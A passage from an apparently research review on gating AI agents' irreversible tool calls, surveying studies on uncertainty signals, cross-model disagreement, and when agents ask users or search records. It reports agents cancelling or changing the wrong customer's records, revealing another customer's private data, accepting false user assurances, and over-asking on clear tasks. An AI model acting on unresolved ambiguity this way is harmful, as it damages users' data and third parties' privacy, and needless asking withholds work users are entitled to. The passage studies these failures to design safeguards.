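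Abichandani and colleagues did not test whether disagreement still predicted failure after training. A developer who relies on a gate would need to test this before and after training, on instructions whose intended meaning is known. It also seems safer to reward agreement only on complete instructions, where there is one right action.

### Would a second model disagree?

If one model consistently misreads an instruction, a model from another developer may not make the same mistake. The harness could prompt both models to identify the database the user wants deleted and pause if their answers differ.

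Some evidence suggests that a second model can help detect these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. They also trained a classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answers. Combining this with the first model's classifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used only the models' text. In a group of five small models, disagreement between models was higher on wrong answers precisely when a model's own samples agreed.

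Other studies found that models share many errors:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers hundreds of models and shows that two models that are both wrong often choose the same wrong answer. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.
- Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found 159 questions on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, about 3.5 times as many as they would expect if the two models failed independently. Hard questions would produce some of that overlap.
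- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

These results are a bigger problem for voting than for a gate, which can pause when any model disagrees instead of going with the majority. In the Colombian study, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some model had the right answer to most of the questions that the vote got wrong. With 15 models, though, at least one will also often disagree with a correct majority.

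In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on the same 14 of 46 science questions, and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 was wrong on roughly half of the 46, so Sonnet gave a different answer on more than half of the questions GPT-4.1 missed. But across the three Claude models tested, the majority answer differed from GPT-4.1's on 37% to 52% of all the questions. A gate with a second model would therefore catch many errors that resampling misses, but on material this hard it would also pause very often.

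Shared defaults may be a bigger problem for instructions, because models learn ordinary usage from much the same text. The bug report that both Claude and GPT-5 misread is an example. In the same study, at least three of the four models failed seven of the 50 tasks on every run, even though they submitted a fix each time. On another 16 tasks, only one model failed in this way, and a second model would be most likely to help with those.

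### Paraphrases and rival readings

Paraphrases are cheaper than a second model, but they expose only errors that depend on the wording. A model that reads "old" as a date will probably read "oldest" or "aged" the same way. In the financial study, consistent wrong answers made up 5.3% of GPT-5.5's results and 6.4% of Opus's when the question was paraphrased, compared with 4.9% and 5.0% when only the prompt for reasoning varied. Rewording the question was no better at preventing consistent wrong answers than varying the reasoning prompt.

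Reordering the options had mixed results. When Ding shuffled them on 48 science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%, which suggests that much of the agreement depended on position. But in the financial study, the newer models often repeated their consistent errors after reordering. Listing the three databases in a different order is still an easy check worth trying.

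The harness could ask the model for several different things that "old" might mean here, and then which database each meaning selects. This would not depend on how often the model samples each reading. None of these studies tests such a prompt before a destructive action. In the closest experiment, Mehta told agents to state their understanding of the bug before editing. Success rates barely changed, going from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. But that prompt asked for only one interpretation, which an agent with a fixed misreading can supply without considering another.

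The main risk of asking a model for rival readings is that it can invent one for almost any sentence. The harness could limit false alarms by counting a rival only if it is plausible and changes the action. In "delete the old staging database", "old" could refer to the database's age, its name or its recent replacement, and each reading selects a different database, so the gate would pause the call. For "delete `staging_v1`", reasonable readings would all select the same database, and the call could go ahead.

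## Should an uncertain agent ask the user or look for itself?

After a pause, the agent may have to get the missing information from the user or from the system. The two sources are hard to separate because an agent often finds out that an instruction is ambiguous only by looking something up, and what it finds depends on how much its search tool shows.

### What the search shows

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", when two reservations were under that name. They kept the request fixed and varied what the search returned. Each of the 16 tasks gave the agent a search tool, a tool for opening a record and one irreversible action. Each agent made 80 runs under each version of the search. Nothing in the records showed which reservation the user meant, so an agent that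 cancelled either one without asking was guessing.

The table shows the share of runs in which the agent acted. The first column of figures is the average for 36 earlier agents from many developers (35 for the version with a note). The other columns show results for the newest models the researchers could test in October 2026.

| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
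|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| The first of two; the tool's description mentions the limit | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

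A count and a full list both show that two reservations match, but the count stopped far fewer of the earlier agents. Most of them reported the number correctly in a separate test, so they hadn't missed it. Whether they acted seems to depend on whether they opened the second record, which took one more search call. Earlier agents acted in 8.4% of the runs where they had opened it and 73.9% of those where they had not.

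Each agent chose whether to open the record, so part of this gap may just reflect that some agents are more careful than others. But the gap was still 48 percentage points between runs of the same agent on the same task. Raising the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the record from 8% to 95%, and cut the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%. When only one reservation matched, it still acted almost every time, so the higher effort had not simply made it act less often in general.

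Agents in ordinary use may look for information even less often. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) examined production logs from software that connects coding agents to workplace services and found no case of an agent requesting the next part of a result that the software had cut short.

The newest models' caution depended on whether the search results indicated a second reservation. When the search counted it, they opened it every time and then never cancelled either one. When the search gave no sign of it, they cancelled the reservation they saw at least 93% of the time.

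### Does the user's own description help?

Zhao and colleagues also ran tasks in which the user states something that a record can contradict. In one, the user says "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty", but the folder's record shows one item. For the 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when such claims were true, a count of the contents worked as well as a list. They acted in 28% of runs with the count and 29% with the list. Without the words "It is empty", they acted in 67% and 69% of runs, so the false claim made them safer, apparently because it gave them something to check.

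A false claim about the *other* record had the opposite effect. When the user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" but the search showed two, the share of runs in which agents acted rose from 65% to 78%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check a claim against the record they are about to change, but accept a claim about any other record without checking. This is only one possible explanation, because the two sets of tasks differ in several ways. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) also found that when a required record was missing, agents responded more to a requester's assurance that someone had already checked it than to its absence.

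This is a problem for a stability gate, because a user who writes "delete the old staging database, there's only one" probably makes the agent's readings more uniform, whether or not the statement is true.

### When may an agent act?

A request usually takes something for granted, which linguists call a presupposition. "The flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that exactly one reservation fits. Under the standard that Zhao and colleagues propose, an agent may act only if every claim behind the action meets one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

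- The agent has seen that the claim holds, for example because a search that lists every match returned one reservation.
- The user has answered. The agent raised the claim as an open question, and the user named a reservation or explicitly authorised the action as it stood.
- The agent has told the user about the doubt while the user can still undo the action.

The last condition cannot justify an irreversible action, so a gate can rely only on looking and asking. Even when an action can be undone, agents that take it may not mention the other record. The researchers gave 13 earlier agents a tool for reversing the action. Those that had held back acted more often with it, but of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 mentioned the other record in at most half of those runs.

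This standard is stricter than a stability gate, because it requires the agent to look or ask no matter how unlikely a second record is. An agent that guesses correctly without doing either still violates it. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) treats ambiguous questions the same way in its test, counting a correct guess as missing the ambiguity.

The strictness can lead to unnecessary questions. If a search returns only the first match, the agent can't tell whether the match is unique, so it has to ask before every action, which would bring back approval fatigue. If the search returns a count or a full list, the agent can act when there is one record and ask when there is more than one.

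### Why resampling can't find a hidden record

Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can be selectively careful if its tools return the same results whether or not care is needed. For example, Sophia Silva might have one reservation or two, while the request, the agent's standing instructions and the results of every lookup it may make are the same in both cases.

The agent starts with the same text in both worlds, so the probability that it searches, the probability that it asks and the probability that it cancels are each the same in both. If it searches, it gets the same results with the same probabilities, so the probabilities for its next move are also the same. This repeats after each lookup until the agent asks a question or acts. The chance that it cancels before asking anything is therefore the same in both worlds.

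Small differences between the worlds weaken the result only slightly. If some detail revealed the second reservation in one conversation in twenty, and never appeared in the other world, the two rates could differ by at most five percentage points.

A companion result to the proof covers any added check that works from the agent's transcript, including a line in the prompt, a separate verifier or a gate in front of the call, so it applies to a stability gate too. If the two worlds look the same in the transcript, the check must reduce how often the agent acts by the same amount in both.

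Suppose the server's search returns `staging_old` and silently drops `staging_v1`. Even if the agent's reading is sampled ten times, the agent has only one database to choose from each time. Rewording the instruction or giving the same transcript to a second model does not reveal the other one. A very strict gate might still pause 20% of these deletions, but it would also pause 20% of deletions where `staging_old` really is the only match, so its AUROC for this kind of error is 0.5.

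The experiments fit the proof. When the earlier agents could see only the first match, none of their rates of acting differed by more than 12.5 percentage points between cases with one matching record and cases with two. The researchers then told agents in the system prompt to stop and ask if a description fitted several records. For 23 of the 36 agents, this cut acting on the first match by more than 20 points even when there was no other record, and every agent's rates for one and two records stayed within 9 points of each other. The note that others may match had a similar effect on the newest models, cutting their rates of acting to 3–14% with two reservations and 4–13% with one.

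To do better, the agent has to ask a question or gain a new way to look for information. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents use such an option when they have one. It pairs an unsafe situation with a matching safe one and removes the facts that tell them apart from the ordinary tool responses. In one condition, it adds a separate tool that returns those facts on request.

A search that reports a count does distinguish the two cases, so a gate could work there, depending on its design. If the harness samples ten answers to "Which reservation does the user want cancelled?" when only one reservation is in view, all ten may name that one. Nobody has tested this. Rerunning the lookups as well as the answer should help, because agents varied in whether they looked. In 210 of the 576 combinations of earlier agent and task, some of the five runs opened the counted record and others did not.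 A simpler rule would have the harness fetch every matching record before it collects any readings.

### A second customer with the same name

To see whether hidden records cause harm in a standard test, Zhao and colleagues modified tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. Its retail store has a tool that looks up a customer by name and postal code and returns only the first match. No two of the store's 500 customers have the same name and postal code, so the original tasks can't show what happens when the tool hides a second match. They added a customer with a matching name and postal code to 87 tasks and ran 13 earlier agents on each.

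When the tool returned the wrong customer, agents changed that customer's orders or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations. They revealed some of that customer's data to the requester in more than 90% of conversations. Two of the newest models did little better, with Claude Opus 5.5 making 11 changes to the wrong account in 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol making 7 in another 40.

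The researchers then tried three other lookups. The table shows results for a simulated user who knows their own street address, averaged over both orders in which the requester and the second customer can appear in the store's records.

| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one customer | – | – | 66.0% |
| Original, two customers | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
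| Returns both accounts | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns both, with part of each street address masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns an account only when the street matches | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% |

Showing both accounts prevented most of the wrong changes but gave agents private data to leak, since they usually opened both profiles to tell them apart. Masking reduced the private data they saw but left street names visible. When agents asked the user to choose, they named the other customer's street in almost two thirds of the conversations the researchers could check.

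The street check did best. When two customers matched, the tool returned no account and an error that requested a street address, so the agent had to ask the user. The design guaranteed the check's two zeros, because the tool never returned the other account. The more informative result is that agents completed about as many tasks as they did with a single customer. The test assumed a truthful user who knew the address. Anyone else who knew it would also pass, so a real shop would still need to authenticate its customers.

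This repair combines looking and asking. The agent learns from the store's records that two people share a name, and the user supplies the detail that distinguishes them. Asking achieves little if the user has no such detail. In 59 of the 87 original tasks, the user knows only a name and postal code, which fit both customers. The two newest models made 14 of their wrong changes after asking the user about the account. In ten of those cases, the user's reply could not distinguish the two customers, and in the other four, the user told the model to continue.

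A user's answer can also make things worse. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites for simulated users, one agent asked four users which year they meant. All four answered 2025 or 2026, but the site had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. The original request succeeded when the agent didn't ask. The agent would have seen which years were available by looking at the site.

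It isn't clear how often deployed tools hide records in this way. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools. Of those that came from agent toolkits and Model Context Protocol servers and capped their results, 40% didn't indicate when more records existed, usually because the tool had dropped a signal that the underlying service provided. But nearly all of these return at least ten records, so an agent would normally see both of two matches. Only four of the 418 clearly return only the first of several matches, and three of those are in benchmarks. The researchers picked the toolkits by hand, so these figures are rough.

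### A rule for choosing

Even with a complete list, a gate has to choose between asking the user for the missing information and looking for it itself. PROUR, the system from Li and colleagues, sets a threshold for each of its two measures of doubt. It asks the user if the readings disagree too much. If they don't, but too much doubt remains within each reading, it looks for evidence. Otherwise it acts. Asking comes first because the right thing to look up may depend on what the user wants.

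In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to move to a later flight. An agent that only asks questions finds out what the customer means by "later", but then asks for a ticket number it could have looked up itself. An agent that only looks things up finds the reservation and the available flights, but books the wrong flight because it never asked what "later" meant.

Li and colleagues measured how often agents needed each source in past conversations on tau-bench. GPT-5.5 labelled each decision, and people corrected the labels. Of the 19,022 points of uncertainty, the system held the missing information in 89.1% and the user held it in 10.9%. The largest group, 6,438 cases, involved identifying the right customer, order or reservation. In another 645, the agent asked the user for something it could have looked up.

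The 10.9% may be too low. When Li and colleagues labelled decisions to set PROUR's thresholds, they treated a customer's email address or order number as a fact about the system, even if the agent had to ask the customer for it. If the larger count followed the same convention, agents need the user more often than 10.9% suggests. Tau-bench's customers also follow a script with a definite goal, whereas someone who types "clean up staging" may not have decided what that covers. The count also weights every decision equally, so it is weak evidence about the few that precede a deletion.

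Still, if a gate's only option is to have the agent ask the user, the agent will ask too often. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks with easily confused targets, such as two people called Alex. When the models had to act, they chose the wrong target in 26% of runs. A gate that let them act only if one candidate clearly stood out removed all of these errors, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74% to 31.7%.

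Only five of the 60 tasks were truly ambiguous. The published rates imply that the gate paused 205 of 300 runs, and that in 180 of those the instruction and the records were enough to identify the target. Some of those 180 pauses prevented a mistake, but the agent could in principle have resolved them all by checking the records more closely instead of asking the user.

### Does routing improve results?

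Li and colleagues tested PROUR on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from tau-bench. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acted as the agent and estimated the uncertainty. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote questions for either the user or a component that could search but not change anything. Training rewarded this smaller model when the reply to its question made the user's true goal or the correct next action more probable.

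| Method | Retail | Airline | Average success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% | 28.90 |
| Only looks | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% | 30.70 |
| Only asks | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% | 23.20 |
| A prompt chooses between asking, looking and acting | 23.50% | 28.00% | 25.75% | 23.39 |
| PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% | 21.33 |

PROUR did best on average and needed the fewest steps, but it still failed more than 70% of tasks. Its lead over the prompted choice is small, at about four retail tasks and less than one airline task. A separate set of 240 labelled airline decisions provides stronger evidence for the measurement. PROUR reached 74% on these, compared with 54% for the prompted choice, on a score that balances missed cases against false alarms across the three options.

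Much of the gain came from better questions. When an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the questions and the routing stayed the same, average success was 24.05%, barely above the 23.60% of the best earlier method compared. Larger agents benefited more from the full system, with success rising from 25.19% to 40.25% for Qwen3-32B and from 37.12% to 48.20% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Li and colleagues did not test models as capable as those that opened every counted reservation. Such models may need less help deciding when to look.

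PROUR also measures uncertainty at every step. Measuring only every fourth step lowered success to 23.00%, and every eighth step to 19.55%. A gate that measures only before irreversible calls would therefore probably not complete many more tasks, because it would miss most of the earlier moments when a question or a lookup would have helped.

Task success is an indirect measure of safety. Li and colleagues do not report how often PROUR changed the wrong record, and the original tau-bench tasks contain no customers whom the store's lookup could confuse. If a second customer were hidden, every reading of the instruction would lead to the same account, so little uncertainty would remain and PROUR would act.

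## Do models ask for clarification too rarely or too often?

A stability gate takes over part of an agent's decision about when to ask, so it is useful only if agents make that decision badly on their own. Current models both over-ask (ask when the instruction is clear enough to act on) and under-ask (act when it is not). Which error is more common depends on the model, the harness, the kind of task, and even a sentence in the prompt about how busy the user is.

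### Why one rate is not enough

Suppose 30 of 100 instructions leave something important open. One agent asks for clarification on 27 of those 30 and on 3 of the 70 clear ones. Another asks at random, on 9 of the unclear instructions and 21 of the clear ones. Both ask 30% of the time, but only the first agent's decision to ask depends on whether the instruction is unclear.

The first agent asks about 90% of unclear instructions and 4% of clear ones, while the second asks about 30% of each. To distinguish the two agents, a benchmark needs both kinds of instruction, as in AgentAbstain's paired tasks, and a defensible way to classify each instruction as clear or unclear. HumanAgencyBench (2025) had already scored chat assistants on asking clarifying questions, but newer studies test agents that have tasks to complete.

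### Long tasks with a piece missing

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with long tasks that models can make good progress on and removes information from the instructions. A language model splits each instruction into pieces and labels each piece as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. It also scores, as 0, 0.5 or 1, how critical each piece is and how easily an agent could guess it. The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability), so a piece that is essential and impossible to guess scores 1. The benchmark deletes one or two pieces from each task.

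Agents then attempt the shortened task several times. If every run fails, the missing piece is critical. If some runs succeed but end in different states, the task is divergent. If all the runs reach the same successful end, the missing piece is benign, because agents can reliably fill it in.

The researchers discard a variant if the deletion produces a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" might become "Find me all users". No sensible agent would ask about the second version, so acting on it isn't under-asking. But a user who forgot to type the age range would still get the wrong list, and a stability gate wouldn't pause the agent because every reading would be the same.

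The final set has 285 variants drawn from three benchmarks. Agents could ask questions of a simulated user, who knew the missing information and answered only questions about it. The table shows how often each model asked. The last two columns cover only trials in which the agent asked at least one question. For those trials, a language model judged whether the agent had over-asked or under-asked.

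| Model | Asked: tool use | Asked: office work | Asked: code repair | Over-asked | Under-asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 8% | 31% |

GPT-5.2 seems to ask questions largely out of habit. Of the 100 tool-use variants, 20 were benign. Since GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of trials, it must have asked in at least 85% of the benign ones, even if it asked in all the rest. Asking did help it complete more work. With the user available, the share of code-repair variants that GPT-5.2 solved at least once in three tries rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet rarely asked on those tasks and did not improve, although it started higher, at 79%.

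The 31% figure for Gemini 3 Flash probably understates how often it should have asked, because it counts only trials in which the model asked something but still missed information it needed. It leaves out the trials in which the model asked nothing, which were half of the tool-use trials and all of the code-repair trials. GPT-5.2 also under-asked in 21% of its trials with questions, so a model can ask unnecessary questions and still fail to ask a necessary one.

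How often a model asks is easy to change. Pu and colleagues added a note about the user to Sonnet's prompt and ran 300 trials with each version. Sonnet asked 266 questions when the note described a user waiting in a live session to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The extra 142 questions raised its progress on the tasks by about nine percentage points. Sonnet also distinguished to some extent between critical and benign gaps, averaging 0.99 questions per trial on critical gaps with the waiting user and 0.22 on benign gaps with the executive.

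### What a late question costs

An agent that asks the right question may still ask it too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of the LHAW variants and gave agents the missing information at fixed points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the usual length of the task. The agents couldn't ask for it themselves, so the results measure how much the information helped at each point. The table shows how often at least one of three runs succeeded.

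| Missing piece | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Input, tool use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped a lot at the start but not at all by 70% of the way through. The code-repair results contradict the abstract's claim that information given after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never asked, because even information at the 90% mark beat no information. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences between neighbouring columns mean little.

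In a separate test, three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks and could ask for clarification at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet 50%, well after the best time to learn a missing goal.

A 52% rate of asking isn't enough to call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, as Gulati and colleagues do, because every one of these tasks had something missing and asking more often could simply be better judgement. LHAW also found far higher rates (87%, 79% and 32%) for the same models on the same office benchmark. The two studies used different selections of tasks, and the gap between their results shows that a single rate is weak evidence of a model's general tendency.

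If a gate pauses the agent only before an irreversible call, the agent will often ask for clarification late. How much the delay hurts depends on what the agent has already done. In Gulati and colleagues' model, *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing information. Learning that information at time *t* is worth at most 1 − *C*(*t*) times its value at the start.

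If the agent that has to delete an old staging database has only listed the databases and read some notes, none of its work has depended on which database the user meant. *C*(*t*) is zero, so under this model nothing has yet reduced the value of asking. If the agent has spent an hour moving a service off `staging_old` and the user meant a different database, asking just before the deletion can't recover that work. It can still prevent the wrong database from being deleted, but a measure of completed tasks would miss that benefit.

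### What makes an agent ask

In UnderSpecBench, the DevOps benchmark described earlier, Ji and colleagues found that agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer. Vaguer intent had a less regular effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked 30.2% of the time when the intent was clearest, 63.1% at the third level, and 49.6% at the vaguest. A larger blast radius raised its rate of asking only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

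Their explanation is that when a target is missing, the agent can see and list the candidates, so it has an obvious question to ask. A dangerous setting doesn't point to any particular missing fact. If this is right, agents ask when a question is obvious, regardless of how much depends on the answer, and a gate that focuses on irreversible calls would add the attention to stakes that they lack.

How often a model asked for clarification also depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode. In OpenCode, more of its runs ended with a plan or a dry run, leaving the user with neither a finished task nor a question to answer. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking a more obvious option, perhaps through a dedicated tool, but they did not test this.

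*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the harness more systematically. It tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses. Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. The study ran every combination of model, harness and task version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

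Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version. The last column of the table shows how many of the failures that complete instructions could have prevented were in runs where the agent asked a question.

| What is wrong with the instruction | Asked | Succeeded | Preventable failures with a question |
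|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 12.7% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 37.0% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 7.0% |
| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, so the low success rates with incomplete instructions come mostly from the missing information. By this measure, agents failed to ask for needed clarification much more often than they asked unnecessarily. Even when the goal was missing entirely, they asked in fewer than a third of runs.

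The low asking rates in the two constraint rows need different interpretations. When a restriction was missing, agents finished 77.5% of tasks but broke the unstated rule almost every time. An agent with no sign of a rule has little reason to ask about it, so the 4.9% asking rate isn't clear evidence of poor judgement. When the restriction was present but ambiguous, agents had something to ask about but asked in only 5.8% of runs, and 53% of runs broke the restriction. A gate might catch some of these cases, but only if it sampled readings of what the agent may do as well as of what the user wants done.

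Agents in the NullClaw harness asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. They also asked more often when the instructions were complete, but only by about 6 percentage points, compared with 17 points when information was missing and asking was useful.

The effect did not hold for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% and 19.4%. A developer's models also don't keep the same tendency over time. GPT-5.2 asked in at least 81% of trials on every LHAW benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.2% here. However, LHAW's agents had a dedicated tool for asking, and the tasks were different. A team that picks a model because it asked sensible questions in one harness can't assume it will do so in another.

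### Teaching a model when to ask

Developers can also try to train better judgement into the model. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, began by testing prompts on a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with questions about financial tables. One prompt made the model ask for clarification every time. Another let it choose, and it asked for clarification on 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random. Its clarifying questions were also vague. When a user wanted a figure but hadn't named the year, the model asked for "more context", and the user repeated the request.

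Their training method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. The first grades how useful a question was. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and again without it, and the reward depends on the difference between the logarithms:

information gain = log *P*(correct answer | with reply) − log *P*(correct answer | without reply)

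If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If the user merely repeats the request, it is close to zero. The second reward concerns when to ask:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

After training, the 7B model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones. Removing the second reward lowered those rates to 17.1% and 3.6%. Removing the first reward had much less effect on when the model asked, but its answers after asking became less accurate. Knowing when to ask and what to ask therefore seem to be largely separate skills.

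Even with the trained model, about three in five requests for clarification would be unnecessary, because only 16% of questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. A stability gate has the same problem whenever misread instructions are rare.

The frozen copy mattered, because when the model in training scored its own questions, it asked for clarification in only 23.3% of ambiguous cases. Li, Wu and Meng see the same weakness in InfoPO, a related method that rewards a question by how much the user's reply changes what the agent does next. That measure is close to what a gate needs, since an answer that wouldn't change the action isn't worth waiting for.

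In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) present AskBench, a benchmark that removes details from ordinary questions or inserts false claims, and gives the model's grader a checklist of every point the model has to settle before it answers. In training, a model loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that addresses nothing on the checklist. It gains 0.8 for covering some of the checklist and 1 for covering all of it. They report that training with these rewards improved both accuracy and coverage of the checklist.

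Every AskBench item is faulty in some way, so over-asking there means continuing to ask after all the listed issues have been settled. The researchers use another benchmark, IN3, which includes clear tasks, to test whether a model asks for clarification when the request is already clear.

None of this training involved irreversible tool calls. Prompting failed in CIGAsk's tests, but that may be specific to small, older models. Notes in the prompt did change Sonnet's behaviour in LHAW, and OpenAI's written confirmation policy reduced unauthorised transactions by its newer models.

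### Does an uncertainty signal beat the model's own decision?

The gate is based on the claim that using a measured signal to trigger pauses works better than letting the agent decide when to pause. Matsnev comes closest to testing this. The model had to ask for clarification if its score for how incomplete the request was reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the comparison condition, the same model could ask at any time and was told to ask if the goal was ambiguous. It also rated its confidence in its actions, but the rating didn't trigger anything.

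Five models attempted about 100 shopping tasks and 100 simulated household tasks under each condition. Half the tasks lacked a detail, such as the colour of a product or the object to move. The main measure is F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks on which the model asked. The table shows the published results averaged over the five models and adds a simple rule for comparison.

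| | Shopping: own decision | Shopping: signal | Household: own decision | Household: signal | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Correct decisions to ask or not | 32% | 49% | 58% | 68% | 50% |
| Tasks completed | 10% | 10% | 41% | 37% | – |

The signal beat the model's own decision on F1 in every pairing of model and task set except one of the ten, DeepSeek-v3.2 on household tasks. Part of the improvement came from better choices about which requests to ask about, not just from asking more often. The published rates for DeepSeek on shopping tasks imply that, without the signal, it asked for clarification on 5 of the 50 incomplete requests and 31 of the 50 complete ones. With the signal, it asked on 35 of the incomplete requests and 29 of the complete ones.

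But the models' own decisions about when to ask are a weak baseline. On the shopping tasks, the signal was right 49% of the time, about as often as always asking or never asking would be. It did better on the household tasks, at 68%. The extra questions also didn't help the agent get more done, even though the simulated user supplied the full goal whenever the agent asked about a task with missing information. Matsnev attributes this to producing the scores, which left less of the model's reasoning for the task. A gate that collects its readings in separate runs should avoid that particular problem.

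The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the score. The prompt that requested the score included advice to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option. That advice alone might have improved the model's decisions. The prompt also contained the rule that the model must ask a question when the score is high, whereas a gate would enforce that rule from outside the model.

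The threshold was also difficult to choose, because a value chosen for one model could leave another asking almost no questions. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 4% of incomplete tasks, down from 48%. DeepSeek asked on 98%, up from 93%, and its questions became more accurate.

SAGE-Agent, a system by Suri and colleagues, uses a more structured signal. It tracks uncertainty about the details of a tool call and values a question by how much the agent expects to gain from the answer. Matsnev reports that training on this basis raised a small model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%. That result compares a model before and after training, so it doesn't show whether the signal would beat a capable model's own judgement.

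Neither system decides when to ask by comparing repeated readings of the instruction. The evidence that an uncertainty signal can improve on a model's own decisions therefore comes from a score the model gives itself. Researchers could also use Matsnev's tasks to directly test a system that asks when its sampled readings disagree.

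## When should the gate fire, and what does a pause cost?

Any measure of doubt needs a cut-off, which should depend on the losses from a mistake and from a pause. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed call rests on a misreading, *L* the loss if the wrong action goes ahead, and *c* the loss from a pause, including the user's time and the delay. Without a pause, the expected loss is *pL*. If the user's answer always corrected a misreading, a pause would replace that loss with *c*, so the agent should pause when *pL* > *c*.

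Users sometimes approve the wrong action anyway. If *r* is the chance that their answer corrects the misreading, a pause still leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, and the rule becomes:

pause when *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

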